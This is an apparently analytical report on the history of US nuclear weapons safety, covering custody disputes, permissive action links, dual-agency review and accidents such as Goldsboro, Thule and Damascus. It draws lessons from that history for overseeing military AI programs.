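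The members review accident reports, past inspection results, and analyses of how a malfunction, a mistake or a malicious insider could launch the missile. They also watch crews at work, then decide whether the missile meets the four standards. If it does not, they can draft safety rules that would make it meet them, or rules that permit "continued operations with an identified vulnerability" while making the missile as safe as its mission allows. If they find an immediate hazard, the chair can recommend halting operations.

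The group can only recommend, and the manual states that it has no oversight responsibility. But it has some protection against pressure. Every member signs the report, and nobody may change its substance afterward. Members who disagree attach a signed minority opinion. The Air Force must give reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation and report every year on unfinished corrections.

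Draft rules then go to the Joint Staff, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Department of Energy for comment. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, a civilian, approves or rejects them. The manual allows about 60 days from the end of the study to the distribution of the rules. The Air Force may not take custody of the weapon or carry out any operation with it until rules are in force. Afterward it may add stricter rules but may not change the approved ones. A new group reviews the missile in its second year and then at least every five years.

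This civilian control restrains the Air Force, but the office that approves the rules has other interests in the missile. The under secretary is also responsible for buying and maintaining weapons, and the assistant secretary who recommends approval of the rules also plans the modernization of the nuclear stockpile.

Once the missile is in service, the Air Force must inspect each unit that stores, assembles, maintains or transports its warheads at least every 24 months, unless the assistant secretary grants a waiver. Inspectors examine technical work, security, safety, the condition of the weapons and the reliability program, mostly using training weapons. Each service inspects its own units, and the main safeguard against leniency is that the Defense Threat Reduction Agency oversees some of the inspections.

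When a unit fails, the service must tell the assistant secretary within 24 hours and describe the deficiencies in detail. Failure matters because commanders rely on these inspections to certify units, and only certified units may work with nuclear weapons. Many civilian regulators would like to have this combination of a fixed schedule, rapid reporting to a senior official outside the service, and a license that depends on passing. An equivalent for AI would need an agreed list of things to inspect, but an AI model can change substantially with each new version, unlike a bomb unit's tools and procedures.

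### The second department

The Department of Defense holds nuclear weapons, but the Department of Energy, a civilian department, designs the warheads and remains responsible for the safety of their design. Neither is supposed to be the sole judge of whether a weapon is safe. One aim of the Department of Energy's August 2026 order is to protect public health and safety "by providing dual-Agency judgment and responsibility for surety".

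Each department examines the other's work. The Department of Energy certifies the warhead's design, and a joint review group checks that it meets the requirements. A service's surety group may still restrict a certified warhead if it believes the warhead would be unsafe in the conditions where crews will use it. In turn, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of Defense* (2009) requires the department's officials to concur, or refuse to concur, in the military's safety rules. The department's member of the surety group must never have worked on the weapon under review and may not advocate for it. This is stricter than the military's own condition, which covers only current responsibility for the weapon. If the Department of Energy doubts that the rules are adequate, it can ask to send a team to watch crews in the field.

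Disagreements go first to staff on both sides, then to the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after warheads, and finally to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Departments of Defense and Energy.

The two departments describe this power differently. According to the Department of Energy, its officials give or withhold concurrence. According to the Department of Defense, objections from the Joint Staff or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency must be "resolved" before the under secretary approves the rules, while those from the Department of Energy need only be "considered". The Department of Energy could also press its objections through the Nuclear Weapons Council's safety committee, whose objections must be resolved, but it would have to persuade that committee first, so its refusal is not a plain veto.

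The written rules for nuclear surety include a check by the Department of Energy, which is outside the armed services. This weakens the claim that military discipline alone kept nuclear weapons safe. A military AI program that copied the screening and the paired operators but had no second department would copy only part of the system. The company that builds the model is a poor substitute for that department because the government can bar it from federal contracts, as it did Anthropic. The Pentagon cannot drop the Department of Energy as a supplier, and the department's objections go to a joint council.

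Critics can fairly argue that the two departments are too alike for this to count as independent review. Both exist partly to keep the nuclear arsenal ready. The National Nuclear Security Administration is responsible for the reliability and performance of warheads as well as their safety. Both departments also follow the same classification rules. Even within a surety group, the manual limits information about specific security vulnerabilities to the chair and members who need to know it, and keeps the findings out of the open report. One department builds the weapons, the other holds them, and they settle disputes between themselves, so neither is the outside body that civilian oversight requires.

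Shared secrecy does help the Department of Energy judge safety rules, though, because its laboratories know how the warheads work. A regulator without access to classified designs could not judge those rules. The department can also have different incentives from the military while sharing its mission. It has no bomber crews to keep on alert and no unit inspections to pass, and it would have certified any warhead that went off by accident. Its order gives the contractors who handle warheads "the authority and responsibility to disallow" operations they judge unsafe.

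Congress provides a further check, but a weak one. The Pentagon prepares annual reports on nuclear surety for the president or Congress, including risk assessments from the services. These reports give elected officials some view of the system, but the departments being judged write them. Dual-agency judgment works as a safeguard only if officials in one department have been willing to refuse the other, even when the other was in a hurry.

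## What the archives show: who introduced the safeguards and who resisted

In the early years of the nuclear age, civilian officials refused the military custody of the bombs. Historians can now follow that dispute, and later ones over locks and aging warheads, through declassified memoranda, hearings and official histories.

### Who should hold the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians, control over the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons. Congress had rejected a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the commission. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret study that Pentagon staff wrote for internal use, covers the 21 years of argument that followed.

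Some supporters of civilian custody feared that the armed forces, with their authoritarian training, "would not be adequately responsive to the public will". Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supported it because he thought that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain, and that the specialists who inspected them were the most likely to see how to improve them.

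The services worried about readiness. In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic weapons organization, argued that crews could rely only on a bomb they had handled, assembled and repaired themselves, and that dividing responsibility between two authorities invites confusion in an emergency. He had grounds for concern, since in April 1947 President Truman had been shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 atomic weapons, none of them assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them.

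After the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On July 21, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked him to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangement and the world situation.

Truman's refusal lasted about two years. By then the commission depended heavily on soldiers. At one storage site, 11 commission employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel. In 1950 Truman let the services keep the non-nuclear parts of bombs overseas and on aircraft carriers. In April 1951 he gave the Air Force a small number of nuclear components. Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, found out about the request indirectly. When he telephoned the White House, he learned that Truman had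 already decided.

The military gained full custody of the weapons at its own sites by 1959, and in 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission handed over the remaining finished weapons. The services won the argument over custody largely because the technology changed. Crews had to be able to fire missiles in silos and submarines within minutes, which made a separate civilian custodian impractical.

In 1961 the commission could still delay weapons transfers and get the president to reconsider them. That February it told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that it would hold back weapons that President Eisenhower had just ordered it to release, until Kennedy had reviewed the order. It worried that the transfers were eroding civilian control. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatrick disagreed, and he was right if civilian control means command by civilians. But each transfer also removed a second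 agency that could hold a weapon back. Kennedy approved most of the plan in May, and the commission released only a first batch until the White House clarified his wording.

### Congress visits the NATO bases

The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the closest thing the nuclear program had to civilian oversight. Its nine senators and nine representatives could hold hearings, propose laws and hire their own technical experts. From 1954 the Department of Defense had to keep the committee fully informed of its nuclear activities, including plans that were not yet final.

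In January 1960 the American general who commanded NATO forces in Europe decided to put allied strike aircraft on alert with complete US nuclear weapons aboard. Two aircraft in a squadron could be ready to take off within 15 minutes. US law forbade any foreign government to possess an American nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense argued that an American custodian kept possession in American hands even when an allied pilot's aircraft carried the bomb. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned of the alert only after it had begun. Its acting chairman, Chet Holifield, accepted that a guard beside a parked aircraft came close to real custody, but thought the Department's argument failed if the aircraft took off.

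Holifield led a tour of the bases in November and December 1960. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic device whose master control would stay with Americans. Holifield described the idea's origin at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The visitors had worried about spies, saboteurs and "a Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country. They also found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. An atomic energy commissioner was on the tour, and the weapons laboratories soon started work on the device.

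The committee's report, which reached Kennedy in early 1961, called for permissive action links (PALs) on all weapons in NATO Europe and accused the Department of Defense of ignoring its legal duty to keep the committee informed. The department's own historians later judged that the department had won custody of the weapons but was about to lose "the war for control", and that this report may have been decisive.

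The Joint Chiefs considered custody, control and security satisfactory and were suspicious of anything that might bypass the established chain of command, according to a National Security Archive briefing republished by OpEdNews as *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

### Kennedy's order and the case against it

Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the NATO allies until they had plans for the locks, the National Security Archive reports. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, then reviewed the technical options in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner distinguished four things a lock might be for:

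- stopping a mentally ill individual from firing a weapon;
- meeting the legal and political requirement of US control;
- preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in combat;
- making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already partly achieved the first aim. The last would need a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if anyone tried to get around the lock. He believed the available locks would protect well against the disturbed individual and would at least deter unauthorized use by troops.

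He set out five programs. The smallest covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on alert, and would take until June 1963. The largest covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces and on carriers in European waters, and would take until August 1964. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the largest in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to pay for it.

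In September Lemnitzer told the committee that locks were useful in certain areas, but that the Joint Chiefs worried about rushing them onto weapons that only Americans handled. He said communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would be left with weapons they could not fire. "We can be disarmed in effect," he said. An enemy who knew this would have one more reason to strike first and aim at the headquarters. A crew waiting for a code might also lose its weapons before it could use them.

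Wiesner had already answered part of this. He wrote that the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, and that any headquarters able to send an order to fire could send a code with it. If commanders were worried about communications, they could give the combination to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the old state of readiness. That answered the services' objection but gave up the lock's main benefit, because the lock could not stop anyone who had the code.

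The committee agreed with Lemnitzer about American forces. Holifield said the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated", and he saw no need to risk delay on American ships. Congress had pressed for locks because it distrusted allied governments, and the White House extended them to American units. Both sources of pressure were civilian, but they disagreed about whether American forces needed locks.

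The military did more than obstruct. In March 1962, before Kennedy's order, Gilpatrick reported that the Department of Defense was urgently developing locks for weapons assigned to allied forces. In *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons safety, the journalist Eric Schlosser recounts that officials renamed the "prescribed action link" the "permissive action link" to make it more acceptable to the services. The program received the government's highest priority in March 1963, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). That November, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for setting nuclear weapon safety rules.

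In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver treats custody and locks as two answers to the same problem. He distinguishes "assertive" control, in which civilians keep a tight hold on the weapons, from "delegative" control, in which officers are free to use them if communications fail. Assertive control helps prevent unauthorized use, but it raises the risk that nobody can use a weapon when ordered to. American policy began with assertive control through civilian custody, moved toward delegation in the 1950s, and recovered some assertive control through the locks. On this reading, neither side was careless; officers gave more weight to the danger that a weapon would not work when needed, and civilians to the danger of unauthorized use.

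Feaver's distinction concerns who may use a weapon, which is only part of surety. It explains less about whether a warhead would stay safe in a fire. His framework also depends on the arrangements working in practice as they do on paper, which is disputed for one missile force.

### The Minuteman codes

NSAM 160 covered weapons assigned to NATO but not the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. Officials were already considering a lock for Minuteman by August 1963, the date of a paper on the subject in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. Minuteman launch centers had a panel with eight number wheels that sent a code to the missiles before the two officers could launch them by turning their keys.

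According to the National Park Service, Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and was a Minuteman launch officer. He later said that the lock code had been 00000000 until 1977 and that the crews knew it. If he was right, the lock was no obstacle to them. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that when the House Armed Services Committee asked about his claim, the military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

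Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 technical manual told crews to keep the code wheels at eight zeros "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code, and crews just turned a switch. A 1978 manual added a step for entering an unlock code. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, explained in its official history for 1977 that it had needed to remove the launch enable code from the launch centers. New panels would work only with a code that arrived with the order to launch.

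The 1973 manual establishes that zeros were the normal setting, but Blair relies on the checklist and on crews' memories to show that the setting stayed at zeros during a launch. The Air Force's denial might be literally true if the working code was stored elsewhere in the equipment. Even then, the command's own history shows that crews did not always need a code from outside, because before 1977 everything required for a launch was already in the launch center.

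The Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts. To make those shifts bearable, it decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on watch. This weakened the two-person rule, so the command needed hardware to compensate. The Air Force introduced a real safeguard itself, 15 years after Kennedy's order for Europe, because it wanted to relax another one. The codes now come from outside bodies, which F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* identifies as the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command.

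### The long wait for safer warheads

By the early 1970s Sandia's engineers had developed their system of strong and weak links. It went into a new bomb in 1977, but thousands of older weapons did not have it. Schlosser describes how Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who rose to vice president, spent years urging officials to fit older weapons with the links or retire them.

Three reviews in five years examined the delay. In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark reported that the government had identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984, which it called "distressing". In 1988 a Department of Energy group under Gordon Moe wrote that "attention to safety has waned". In 1990 a House Armed Services Committee panel under Sidney Drell shared both groups' concern that serious problems known for at least a decade had gone unattended.

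The 1990 panel mainly blamed priorities for the delay in improving older weapons. The improvement program had a limited budget and put the production of new weapons first. Officials expected new models to replace the old ones, so spending money on an old bomb looked wasteful. When the replacements came late or not at all, the old bombs stayed in service. The panel found no technical reason for the Departments of Defense and Energy to delay the improvements further.

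The panel also criticized the groups that reviewed weapons for safety. The service that would use a weapon always chaired them, and most members were usually officers or civilians who reported to that service. An officer who delayed a weapon his superiors wanted might harm his career. The panel said this arrangement "builds in career conflict-of-interest issues". The service still appoints the chair.

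The Department of Energy had not made up for this. For more than three years before October 1990, the office that ran its weapons work had no permanent head. The deputy who chaired the new interagency safety committee had to be a serving general or admiral, although he represented the civilian department. The panel wanted to open that job to civilians and to have the Department of Energy chair the Nuclear Weapons Council whenever the council discussed safety. Two of the council's three members came from the Department of Defense.

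The government had begun to act by the time the panel reported. It temporarily took a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, off bombers on alert and modified some nuclear artillery shells. The delay in making other weapons safer lasted until the Cold War ended and the military no longer needed many of them. By 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, considered the panel's concerns mostly resolved, in large part because the government had retired weapons.

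### Correction from within

The services deserve credit for several safeguards. In 1958, two years before the congressional tour of Europe, Fred Iklé of RAND, a research institute that depended on Air Force money, studied the risk of accidental or unauthorized detonation. A Pentagon official, Carl Walske, set the numerical limits of 1968. The Drell panel was impressed by the services' "extreme care and high professionalism" in managing and securing deployed weapons, and it praised the quick repair of the artillery shells as exemplary. Lemnitzer disagreed with parts of the committee's plan but told its members that he found it useful to hear ideas from responsible people outside his organization.

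Declassified records may also understate what officers did on their own. A dispute that reaches the president produces memoranda and hearings, but a sergeant who fixes a bad procedure at one base may leave no record. The archives are good evidence about expensive or contested safeguards, but not about routine ones.

The record only partly supports the common explanation that rivalry leads governments to neglect safety. Kennedy ordered the locks at the height of the Cold War, and the United States has tried to help rivals make their weapons safer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. Ding found that these attempts sometimes failed and that success depended on how complicated the technology was. Governments can share a simple precaution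 by describing it. Sharing a complex one requires a good deal of trust, because their engineers have to work together closely and each side risks revealing secrets about its own weapons.

Ding's finding is relevant to proposals for a PAL for AI. If a laboratory had to explain how its model works to explain such a lock, it would give a rival some of the information it most wants to protect. Rules about who may approve a dangerous training run would be easier to share because they reveal little about the model.

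The Drell panel found that Cold War rivalry led American officials to treat safety with less urgency than military performance. They judged existing weapons safe enough and spent additional money on range or explosive power. A military AI program in a race could do the same whenever it had to choose between testing its current model and training the next one.

In the nuclear cases, the military corrected itself most readily when a change was cheap or helped the mission, as with the Minuteman codes. It moved slowly when a safeguard competed with new weapons for money or might delay a launch. In those cases, people outside the service concerned had to press for the change, and they succeeded soonest when they had both technical knowledge and authority. Agnew had the knowledge, and the committee and the president had the authority. The Sandia engineers knew at least as much about warheads but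 could not order anyone to modify one, and the first modification came 11 years after their recommendations.

Outside oversight could also fail. The Joint Committee worried more about allied colonels than about American crews, and the Department of Energy had no permanent appointee in its senior weapons post while old warheads remained in service. An outside AI regulator would need a legal right to information like the committee's, technical staff of its own, and the power to set deadlines, which the Sandia engineers lacked.

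## What the accident record shows, and two theories that explain it

Officials who put off improving old warheads had one strong argument, that no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Broad Street Review quotes Schlosser, whose history did much to publicize the accidents, as writing that none of the roughly 70,000 nuclear weapons the United States has built since 1945 went off inadvertently or without authorization. How much credit the safeguards deserve depends on how close the weapons came to detonating and whether the armed forces corrected the faults that accidents exposed.

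### How many accidents

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* lists 32 accidents. The department drew up the list after a missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). It counts any unexpected event in which a weapon or radioactive part burns, explodes, leaks, goes missing or endangers the public, as well as any unauthorized launch that could risk war. Twenty-seven of the 32 involved aircraft. Every explosion came from conventional explosive alone, and only two accidents, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, scattered nuclear material widely.

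Thirty-one of the accidents had happened by the end of 1968. That year the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. The department attributes the change to the accidents, the cost, and the arrival of missiles that could do part of the bombers' job.

The total depends on who is counting and how. In *How Many Broken Arrows?*, Maggelet and Oskins (2014) note that the department listed 17 accidents in 1968 and 27 in 1977, and that the list of 32 omits four failed launches of Thor missiles in the Pacific in 1962. Critics reprinted the list in 1981 in *U.S. Department of Defense Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980* and called it "incomplete, uneven, and vague".

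A much longer list, *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, already existed. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, a military body, compiled it in 1967 for commanders with nuclear duties, and Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), he says it covers about 1,000 events in under ten years, many of them trivial. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that counted weapons instead of events and found that at least 1,200 were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

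Some events missing from the official list were worse than some of those on it. In January 1961, the pilot of an F-100 fighter at Lakenheath, a US base in England, accidentally dropped his fuel tanks when he started the engine. The fuel caught fire, and flames surrounded a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft until firefighters put them out. According to Schlosser, the US and British governments both denied that the accident had happened. The official list does include an almost identical accident at a Pacific base two years earlier, in which an F-100's tanks fell off and burned when the pilot pressed the starter.

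### Goldsboro, 1961

Shortly after midnight on January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after it leaked fuel and its right wing failed. Three of the eight crew members died. Two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each fell from the aircraft.

To drop such a bomb on purpose, the crew pulled out its safety pins with a cord and set cockpit controls that sent a 28-volt signal to a safe/arm switch inside it. After release, the remaining steps were automatic. A generator started the batteries, a pressure switch sensed the drop in altitude, a timer ran for 42 seconds, and a switch in the nose closed on impact.

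In one of the Goldsboro bombs, nearly all of this happened without any action by the crew. The twisting aircraft pulled out the pins, the parachute opened, the timer ran to the end, and the nose switch closed when the bomb hit the ground. But the safe/arm switch stayed at "safe", so the firing circuit never charged.

The other bomb fell without a parachute and broke up in deep mud. It hit the ground after 12 to 15 seconds, too soon for its main battery to start. When a disposal team dug out its safe/arm switch, the indicator pointed to "arm". Sandia's engineers concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and broken the contacts, so the switch could not have carried a current.

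Eight years later Parker Jones, a Sandia supervisor, reviewed the case in a memo that stayed secret until 2013. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes his conclusion that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones thought a short circuit during the breakup could plausibly have armed the bomb. An engineer in an internal Sandia film supports his concern, saying that switches of this kind had operated by accident on thirty-some other occasions. William Stevens, who led Sandia's nuclear safety department, says in the same film that some people could argue the bomb worked exactly as designed. Both views fit the facts, because the last barrier held after every earlier one had failed.

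The government had approved a better switch a year before the Goldsboro crash. It kept the batteries from starting unless the crew had armed the bomb, but nobody had yet fitted it to the two bombs on that plane. After the crash, the military withdrew all unmodified bombs of this type until they had the new switch. Seven weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with two modified bombs aboard. The batteries in one came on anyway, probably because a damaged cable let current bypass the switch. Other safety devices worked, and neither bomb's explosive detonated.

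### Thule, 1968

On January 21, 1968, foam cushions that a crewman had put on a heating vent caught fire aboard a B-52 near Thule Air Base in Greenland. Smoke filled the cockpit, the crew bailed out, and one of the seven men died. The bomber crashed on the sea ice, where the conventional explosive in all four of its hydrogen bombs detonated. None produced a nuclear explosion, as one-point safety requires. But nothing in the bombs could stop the plutonium from scattering, and American and Danish workers spent months removing contaminated ice.

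The aircraft was over Thule to watch an early-warning radar. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked or a cable had broken. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that this backup, meant to make warnings more reliable, could have caused a false one. If the burning bomber had hit the radar station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at the same moment, much as it would in an attack.

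Two years earlier, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had proposed ending the airborne alert. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides compromised on four flights a day. The command used one of the four to watch Thule and did not tell civilian officials, because it judged they had no need to know. After the crash, the flights with nuclear weapons stopped. The 1966 and 1968 crashes also led to the safety review that produced Walske's one-in-a-million limit, and to research on explosives that are harder to set off.

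### Damascus, 1980

On the evening of September 18, 1980, airmen servicing a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, found that they had left the right wrench behind. According to Arkansas Online's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015), they used an unauthorized one that had been a doorstop. Its socket fell off, dropped down the silo and punctured a fuel tank. The Air Force evacuated the site, and about 1,400 residents left the area. More than eight hours later, two airmen went in to investigate the leak, and the fuel exploded as they were leaving. One of them, David Livingston, died, and 21 others were hurt. *The Broken Arrow Project* describes how the blast threw the silo's 740-ton door aside and the nine-megaton warhead about 600 feet.

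The warhead stayed intact and leaked nothing, but no one could have guaranteed that beforehand. It was a version of the B53, one of four weapons that Sandia's engineers had judged in the 1970s to need urgent attention because of detonation risks. The procedures had failed much earlier, when a crew under pressure to finish used a different wrench from the one the written rule required. Nobody had a good plan for a punctured tank, although the Air Force had disclosed 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979.

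The Air Force reprimanded Jeff Kennedy, the other man who had gone in. In May 1981 it gave him, Livingston and four others medals for heroism, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*. It retired the last Titan II in 1987.

### Minot to Barksdale, 2007

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the Air Force planned to dispose of them. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The storage crew took out the wrong set, and the people who towed the missiles, loaded them and signed for them did not check them properly. The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. It stood there for hours more before a ground crew noticed the warheads,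 which had been missing for about a day and a half without anyone knowing.

Nothing suggests that the warheads came close to detonating, and their internal locks protected them throughout. But the human safeguards all failed together. Each crew could assume that the previous crew had checked, which is the kind of common-cause failure Brewer warns designers about. Air Force investigators found that airmen at both bases had become lax about weapons-handling rules.

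The response went further than after most accidents. The Air Force relieved several commanders and barred dozens of airmen from nuclear work. In 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its top general after the discovery that the service had also shipped missile nose-cone parts to Taiwan by mistake. The following year, the Air Force put its bombers and land-based missiles under a new Global Strike Command. Civilian control worked well in that Gates used his authority to punish the service's leaders, but he acted after the fact, and no outside inspector had caught the decline.

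### False warnings and an exam

Nuclear retaliation prompted by a false alarm would be far worse than any of these accidents. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet launch. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert within minutes. Test data from an exercise had entered the live system. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate site.

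In June 1980 the screens showed attacks again, twice in four days, this time because of a faulty 46-cent computer chip. The system continually tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip put other digits where the zeros belonged. Schlosser told Michigan Public (2014) that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call in bed saying that 2,200 missiles were on the way. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when his aide called back to say it was a false alarm. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages and added error checks.

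People who insisted on a second source of information stopped both alarms. NORAD removed the specific cause each time, but a different one led to an alarm in 1980.

In January 2014, investigators looking into drug use by Air Force officers found that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force first named 34 officers and eventually suspended more than 90, about half of the launch crews at the base. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions and expected 100. Officers who could have passed without cheating did it anyway to get a perfect score.

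The Air Force maintained that the missiles had stayed safe, and crews also had to show their skills in simulators while inspectors watched. But for some time commanders had been unable to judge crews by their test scores, and they discovered this by accident. The Air Force removed nine commanders, made the test pass/fail, and spent more on the missile force. Reviews ordered by Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel also found older neglect. Three missile bases had been sharing one tool kit for attaching warheads and sending it to one another by FedEx.

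### What zero detonations can prove

By the 3/n bound, 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation show only that the chance of a detonation in any one accident was below about 9 percent. By Schlosser's count, 16 of the 32 could not have produced a nuclear detonation, mostly because the nuclear material was not in the bomb. Counting only the other 16 raises the limit to about 19 percent. If the true risk had been 1 in 10 per accident, the United States would still have had nearly a one-in-five chance of having no detonation in those 16.

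Using the larger counts helps little. Kelly's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone* cites a Guardian report that counted 1,250 weapons in significant accidents and incidents up to 1968. Treating every one as a fair trial would lower the limit to about 1 in 400, still some 2,400 times the one-in-a-million standard.

Sixteen accidents without a nuclear explosion show that the average crash could not easily have destroyed a city. If a typical accident had carried a one-in-three chance of a nuclear explosion, the odds against all 16 ending without one would have been more than 600 to 1.

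But the average is not very informative, because the accidents differed so much in severity. A dented warhead and the Goldsboro bomb each count as one trial. Physics Today's review of *Command and Control* also distinguishes real close calls from minor incidents that revealed a flaw but posed little danger. Most of the risk probably lay in a handful of cases, which is too few to estimate a probability well.

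Weapons also changed. In the late 1950s, designers began to seal the nuclear material inside bombs, which made a crash more dangerous just as the Air Force began keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. Strong links, insensitive explosive and the end of airborne alert later reduced the danger, and Schlosser himself thinks today's weapons are far safer than any before them. The old accidents are therefore weak evidence about current warheads. The official list has had no new entries since 1980, so there are no later accidents on it to show how modern weapons behave in one, and confidence in them has to come from the engineering.

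In the mid-1970s, a review at Sandia could not determine how unsafe some weapons were in a crash or fire. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts that senior officials decided to commission further studies and improve the stockpile gradually, reasoning that no accidental detonation had occurred. Officials running a military AI program could make the same argument after ten years without an accident, and outsiders could not judge it without knowing how many near misses there had been.

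### Two theories

Sociologists and political scientists have drawn opposite conclusions about whether organizations can run dangerous technology safely for a long time.

Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He classified systems by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next, leaving operators no time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads to another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they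 result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a power company and Navy aircraft carriers. Perrow's pessimism seemed misplaced there, because all three did hazardous work with very few disasters. The researchers' approach became known as high-reliability theory. They found leaders who valued safety as highly as output, people who checked one another's work, constant training, and junior staff who could take charge in an emergency when they knew most about the problem.

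| | Normal accident theory | High-reliability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | Bound to happen in the long run | Avoidable with good organization |
| Backups | Add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking | Make up for parts and people that fail |
| Authority | Complexity needs local judgment, tight coupling needs central control, and no one can fully have both | Shared training lets local staff act as the leaders would want |
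| Learning | Blame, secrecy and unclear causes get in the way | Organizations improve through trial, error and simulation |

Armed forces have many of the features that the Berkeley group admired, including money, discipline and frequent drills. If the group's theory holds for nuclear weapons, it supports handing dangerous AI to the military. Perrow's theory would predict accidents whoever had custody, with the risk depending partly on how the military used the system. An analyst has time to catch a mistake in an AI model's document summary, but operators would have no time to catch one made by a model that directs missile defenses in seconds. That model would also be complex in Perrow's sense, because nobody can trace why a trained model gives a particular answer.

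### Sagan's test

Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose nuclear weapons because they looked like a hard case for Perrow's normal accident theory. The Cold War had ended without an accidental detonation or an accidental war, and leaders had every reason to care about safety. If the theory did well even here, that would be strong evidence for it. Since there was no catastrophe to study, he searched the archives for near misses and examined what had caused and stopped them.

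Much of his evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the linked alarm was wired wrongly and signaled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

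A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba toward Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon. Seventeen years later, NORAD again mistook test data for a real attack.

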